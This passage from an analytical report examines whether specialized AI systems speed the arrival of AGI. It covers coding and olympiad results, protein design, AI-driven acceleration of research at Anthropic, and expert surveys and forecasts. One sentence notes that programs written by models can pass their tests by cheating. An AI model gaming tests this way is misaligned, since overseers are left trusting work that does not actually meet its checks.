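A gold medal required about 360 points. The selection procedure helped o1-ioi, since 50 programs chosen at random would have scored 156, but the model still finished in the middle of the field. It needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362. o3 passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions, chosen from about 1,000 programs per problem by simply taking those on which it had used the most computing.

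o3 had also learned to do some of the engineers' work. When it could not easily tell whether a fast program was correct, it often wrote a slow, simple one for the same problem and compared the outputs.

This comparison is an imperfect test of specialization. o1-ioi was adapted from a general model rather than built from scratch as a narrow system, and o3 had more training and newer data. o1-ioi also competed live, while OpenAI tested o3 on the problems afterward. But the comparison shows that a specialized model's lead can be brief. Specialization raised o1's CodeForces rating by 541 points, and by February 2025 the next general model, o3, had scored another 510 points higher without that specialization.

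The specialized system was easier to examine in one respect, because engineers had written most of its selection procedure and could look up why it had submitted one program and rejected another. Engineers did not write o3's strategies, so they have to infer them from what the model writes as it works.

Hand-designed procedures are still useful to developers who don't have the strongest general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to the gold-medal standard at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further by combining contest problems, artificial examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers.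 In both projects, developers added specialization to a general model.

### Mathematical proofs

Google DeepMind moved from specialized to general systems in mathematics within a year. In July 2024 it tested two specialized systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

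People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand for these systems, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but some of the other problems took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours for all six.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points in 2025. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The programmer Simon Willison noted that an OpenAI model got the same score and solved the same five problems. Two months later, Gemini also reached the gold standard at the world finals of a university programming contest, which AlphaProof could not have entered. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini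 achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini solved a problem that no university team had solved.

Specialized and general systems are not sharply distinct. DeepMind gave the general 2025 model extra training on theorem-proving, as well as a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. The specialized 2024 systems already depended on general models. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and trained on about a million problems that a version of Gemini had translated into Lean. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that Gemini's architecture greatly improved the geometry system's search.

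A computer could check AlphaProof's proofs, but Gemini wrote its 2025 proofs in ordinary language, so the Olympiad's graders had to read them. The graders found most of them easy to follow. Luong and Lockhart point out that the graders confirmed that the answers were correct but did not validate the model that produced them.

By September 2026, developers could combine a general model's range with a computer's checking, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem.

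A proof checker such as Lean is a narrow system. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the part of the program that applies those rules is small enough for experts to inspect. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof without trusting the AI model that found it. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a version that leaves out one condition may be much easier to prove.

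### Protein design

In biology, general models have caught up with specialized ones on some tasks but still depend on them. To design a protein that attaches to a particular target, biologists work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold, first finding a suitable shape and then a sequence that will fold into it. They usually do this with specialized models such as RFdiffusion, which generates shapes.

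In 2025, OpenAI had a specialized protein model, GPT-4b micro. Its November 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, said that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how one model designed a protein to attach to the receptor IL-7Rα. The model first suggested how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to search for shapes that would allow that interaction.

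The company Onava made and tested 322 small proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. Of these, 35 attached to their targets, a success rate of 10.9%. RFdiffusion's developers reported 19% in their original paper, but the two experiments used different targets and methods, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The 10.9% also depended on specialized models, which supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which candidates to test.

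OpenAI also compared its general models with specialized ones on a computer, without making the proteins. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists the results.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
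| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% came from an internal research model. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on the three-dimensional part of that task. OpenAI's models are also weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is AlphaFold's specialty. Memorized answers may have raised some of the scores. When discussing GPT-4b micro, OpenAI wrote that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because it is unclear whether higher scores lead to more useful proteins.

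Outsiders cannot use the model that produced OpenAI's strongest results, so they can't repeat the tests or look for tasks on which it fails. Even so, the reported results suggest that general models had not made specialized ones unnecessary by late 2026. A general model can propose a design while narrower models complete and screen it.

### Opaque models with checkable answers

In programming, mathematics and protein design, people now use a general model that nobody fully understands to produce an answer and a much narrower tool to test it. How much a successful test proves depends on the field.

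| Work | Test | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof checker such as Lean | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions |
| Program | Running it on chosen inputs | It gives the expected outputs for those inputs |
| Protein | A laboratory binding test | It attaches to the target, but may not be safe or useful |

Only the proof checker covers every case. A program can pass its tests by cheating, as some did in Vaid's experiments.

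Self-driving cars have no equivalent of Lean. A car has to act within a fraction of a second, and nobody can prove that a particular lane change was the best choice. Engineers can test a driving system on thousands of recorded situations, but the next situation may differ from all of them. They therefore have more reason to want a system they can interpret, which helps explain proposals to put learned components inside a modular architecture.

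Checkable answers partly support the three-part claim. With more narrow checking tools, people can rely on more of what an AGI produces, whatever its design. But these tools don't let people examine the design itself. A model whose proofs all pass Lean could still give a government bad advice, and Lean wouldn't help anyone find out why.

The tools that check answers also help developers make general models more capable. AlphaProof used each proof it found that Lean accepted to strengthen its language model. Developers can similarly train a model on programming by rewarding code that passes tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where computers can check results. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is difficult to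 define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

The evaluation group METR found a corresponding gap in ability when it tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The models were weaker when a task called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

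A funder who pays for a new checking tool may make AGI's answers easier to verify but also bring AGI closer. For example, people could use a reliable automatic judge of research plans to reject bad plans, and developers could use it to train models to write better ones.

### How bounded tasks pay for general models

Revenue from narrow uses of AI can also hasten AGI by funding its development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 his figures covered, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. More revenue pays for more computing, which helps companies build better models and sell more.

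This growth could speed up even if no company grew any faster. OpenAI's revenue had been rising three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose, with invented shares, that OpenAI has 80% of the total and grows 3.5-fold, while Anthropic has 20%. The total then grows by a factor of

0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8.

Once the two companies are the same size, the factor is 6.75, so Todd's figures are weaker evidence of a sudden rise in demand than they first appear. Either rate still provides a great deal of money for computing.

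Customers mostly pay for particular jobs, such as fixing a program or summarizing a contract. When a general model does the job, the payment helps to finance general AI, even if the customer doesn't need a general model. Total revenue doesn't show how much of general AI's budget depends on programming and other bounded tasks. Investors also pay for computing, partly because they expect AGI, and they would have provided some of that money even without coding products.

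Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents describing a contract under which OpenAI had to generate $100 billion in profits before it and Microsoft could declare that AGI had arrived. OpenAI could meet that definition with profits from programming assistants.

Cheap specialized systems might instead take customers away from general models. Tomašev and colleagues expect that even if the strongest general models become much cheaper, specialized ones may still cost slightly less. Todd also describes fierce competition from freely available models, which tends to keep prices down. But the leading companies' revenue still grew quickly.

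Lower prices can raise total spending. If specialised systems cut the price of a task to a fifth and companies respond by buying ten times as many tasks, they spend twice as much. Sales of specialised systems could help pay for general AI when their suppliers also build general models, as is the case for o1-ioi, AlphaProof and GPT-4b micro, although a company that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own computers pays OpenAI nothing.

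General models might have earned even more without cheaper specialized rivals, so the revenue figures don't rule out an effect on demand. Sales records alone can't establish how large that effect is. In RAND's model, replacing human workers brought a large reward, which suggests that developers of general agents would still have a strong reason to pursue the harder jobs even if narrow systems took over the easier ones.

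### Coding systems that speed up AI research

AI companies also use coding systems. A program that writes and tests code for a bank can do the same for a team training the next general model, so programming is the most direct way a narrow use of AI could hasten AGI.

Evidence from early 2025, by contrast, showed that the models of that time slowed experienced developers down. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably speed developers up, but that its method of testing this had become unreliable.

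METR then spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

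Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

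Faster progress could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these numbers to isolate AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer:

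1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

At that pace, work that would have taken five years takes just under three. Staff would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive to reach that pace, because progress also depends on computing power, which coding systems don't supply. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. Because of the new estimate, the group moved its dates for AGI earlier.

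### How far to trust the speed-up

Much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check the most important reasoning behind them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

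Companies also choose how to describe their results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, and it considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

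The difference matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at about that level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company has already crossed it.

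Employees' impressions are weaker evidence. When Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Measuring the amount of code written can also mislead. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that being able to write more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. A team with faster coding tools can test more ideas, but may not find good ones any more often. Work other than coding also limits the overall gain, as slow human steps do in Branwen's argument about tool AI.

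A faster pace today also does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models must supply more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the second stage. Davidson thinks that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of this worry, because progress has already accelerated without hitting such a limit, but that the limit could still appear later.

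Even if METR's estimate is right, the systems that help Anthropic's researchers are general models doing bounded work. Their usefulness may depend on general knowledge, for example when a researcher describes an experiment in a few sentences and the model has to work out what to build. A narrow system trained only on code might help less. To find out, a company would have to give some research teams only narrow coding systems and compare their progress with that of teams using general models.

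Until someone does that, what a narrow system does is a better guide to its effect than how narrow it is. A new protein model gives AI researchers little help with their work, but a tool that writes, tests or speeds up software could help them every day, even if its funders only wanted better accounting programs.

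## Surveys and forecasts

For decades, researchers have asked specialists where AI is heading. Most of their questions are about dates, but a few are about the route to AGI or whether people will understand what AI systems do.

### What specialists expected to lead to AGI

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options listed. The table gives some of the results.

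| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster chips and other hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knew | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Today's general models are neural networks that developers train on very large datasets with fast chips. Those three approaches ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey, and fewer than half of respondents chose each one. The one-third of respondents who chose unknown methods may also have been right, since attention appeared in 2014 and the transformer in 2017, after the survey.

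An integrated cognitive architecture joins separate components, such as memory, perception and reasoning, in a planned arrangement. It is probably the closest option on the list to a modular AGI, and slightly more people chose it than chose neural networks. Many specialists therefore seem to have expected this kind of design to matter a great deal, but the most general systems so far came from end-to-end training. That is a reason to be wary of confident claims today about AGI's design. The specialists were not clearly wrong, though, because an approach can contribute to AGI without determining its layout.

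The sample was also small and lopsided. Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses to 549 invitations. Of the responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. This imbalance could matter a lot, because 46% of the first group chose whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in software), while nobody in the second group did.

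Müller and Bostrom put this question first partly to find out whether people who favored a particular approach would also expect a particular date. They found no relevant correlation. This is weak evidence that the route doesn't affect when AGI arrives, because they compared different people's opinions and never asked anyone what would happen if the field took a different route. A respondent who favors logic and one who favors neural networks could both answer 2040, even if each thinks that spending money on the other's approach would delay AGI by a decade.

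### Whether users will know an AI's reasons

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides the best survey evidence on examinable AI. It reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". To count, a system had to explain accurately, in terms people can follow, how it had reached its decision internally, even if the decision was wrong.

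| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

About three in five respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely, but few of them can have thought it impossible. Taking the midpoint of each answer's range gives an average probability of about 36%.

Respondents were more hopeful about 2043, when their median answer gave a 50% chance that people will be able to trust at least some state-of-the-art systems to explain their actions accurately. Fifteen more years of research might explain the difference, but so might the wording, since "at least some" is a much easier condition to meet than "typical".

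Neither question quite fits the definition of an examinable design. Both are about a system that explains itself, but engineers might be able to trace the reasons for a decision inside a system that can't explain anything, such as a sparse network that closes quotation marks. The questions also don't distinguish between designs, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" may have been thinking only of large language models and might have given a modular system much better odds.

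No newer survey appears to have published answers to the 2028 question. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in July 2025 Katja Grace wrote, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon. An update would be useful because the 2023 respondents answered before models that write out long reasoning became common, and before researchers found that better models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

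### Whether current methods are enough

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Fewer than 475 people may have answered this question, because respondents chose which themes to comment on. For example, only 31% chose the theme on robots and other AI with a physical body, and AAAI warned that this group was self-selected.

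If these researchers are right, AGI needs something that current approaches lack, and narrow projects might supply it. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel's list of weaknesses included long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. A company that built a better memory for a customer-service program might then unintentionally remove an obstacle to AGI. But AGI could equally require a new general method that no narrow project would find. The 76% figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it predates the large advances of 2025 and 2026.

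The panel also left open the choice between modular and end-to-end designs. Its research questions include whether developers can make AI modular, with clear requirements for each component, so that people can assign responsibility when different groups supply the parts. It also asks whether current techniques can train a robot purely end to end. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, as calling the vast investment in scaling "misplaced" because no comparable effort to understand the results had accompanied it.

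### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The forecasts for tasks also varied with the format of the question. Respondents put the 50% point 17 years away when they had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they had to name a probability for a given year.

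Some forecasters break the problem into steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
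| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth understanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a low result. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%. They believe they avoided two possible mistakes, overlooking parallel routes and forgetting that success at one step can make later steps easier. They also set a higher bar than this report's definition of AGI, which requires only intellectual tasks, but dropping the requirement for robots raises their estimate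 only to 0.7%.

A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps could include narrow AI, because a narrow system might affect one step without changing the others. If better chip-design software raised the chance of meeting the cost target from 16% to 32%, the estimated chance of AGI would double. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware that much, and they did not calculate the chance of AGI with and without such tools.

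More recent forecasts differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a commercial AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The experts' median date was 2050, but the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that this date assumes the panel does reach that agreement, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

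By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their forecasts may differ from the panel's partly because the panel answered months before METR reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that mostly extend recent trends, and their simple models gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for AI that can replace researchers. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so an error in those sources would shift many of the dates at once.

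### How well past forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues did not expect AI to have even odds of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics within ten years. OpenAI's models solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, just under three years later. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

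Forecasters have also erred by expecting progress too soon. In 2023, researchers expected 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had first asked about in 2016 to take longer than the earlier respondents had thought.

Even forecasters who follow AI closely change their minds quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, the group made the large change that led to its 2027 forecast. If one company's data can move a forecast that far, the forecast is too unstable to show a small effect of narrow AI.

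### Questions that would test the claim

Even a perfectly stable date could not test the three-part claim. Let n be the probability that narrow AI grows quickly, P₁ the probability of AGI by 2035 if it does, and P₀ the probability if it doesn't. The overall forecast is

nP₁ + (1 − n)P₀.

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 may think narrow AI makes it more likely, makes it less likely, or has no effect. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that narrow AI is built at 80%. The overall forecast is 50% if they give AGI a 55% chance with narrow AI and 30% without it, a 45% chance with it and 70% without it, or a 50% chance either way.

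No forecaster appears to have published one probability of AGI if more narrow AI is built and another if less is built, or a probability that the first AGI will have a design that people can examine. Some have listed new narrow systems among the things that could bring AGI sooner, but have not estimated its probability with and without them. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, but told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. That excludes the relevant case, in which narrow work grows and general work does not.

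A better survey could describe a foundation that will toss a coin on January 1, 2027. If it lands heads, the foundation will spend $50 billion over five years on new narrow AI systems and hire people who would otherwise have worked outside AI. If it lands tails, it will spend nothing on AI. The survey would then ask two questions:

1. What is the probability that AGI exists by the end of 2035 if the coin lands heads, and what is it if the coin lands tails?
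2. If AGI exists by then, what is the probability that the first one has an examinable design, after heads and after tails?

The coin flip rules out common causes, such as cheap chips. Someone who accepts the whole claim might answer 50% and 50% to the first question, and 30% and 20% to the second. Someone who answered 55% and 50% to the first would think narrow AI raises the chance of AGI, which contradicts part of the claim, but could still accept the rest. A second version of the survey should have the foundation hire its staff away from general-model projects, since the answers might be quite different.

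Respondents would also need a test for whether a system is "examinable". For example, engineers with full access to the system might have to identify the reasons for 100 of its decisions, randomly chosen, and then correctly predict in at least 90 cases what it would do if those reasons changed.

The difference between answers about heads and answers about tails could be hard to measure. Suppose researchers asked half of a sample as large as Grace and colleagues' about heads and the other half about tails, and answers typically varied by 30 percentage points from person to person. They could then measure the average difference only to within about 2 points either way. Asking everyone about both outcomes would be more precise, but some people might give matching answers just to seem consistent.

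If a coin were actually flipped, nobody could check the forecasts for the outcome that didn't occur. Researchers could avoid this problem with a smaller experiment. A funder with 200 good applications for narrow projects could fund 100 at random, and forecasters could predict how many methods from each group the developers of general models would be using five years later. The result would show which forecasters understand how narrow work spreads, and their answers to the larger questions would deserve more weight. The experiment wouldn't settle how narrow AI affects the chance of AGI.
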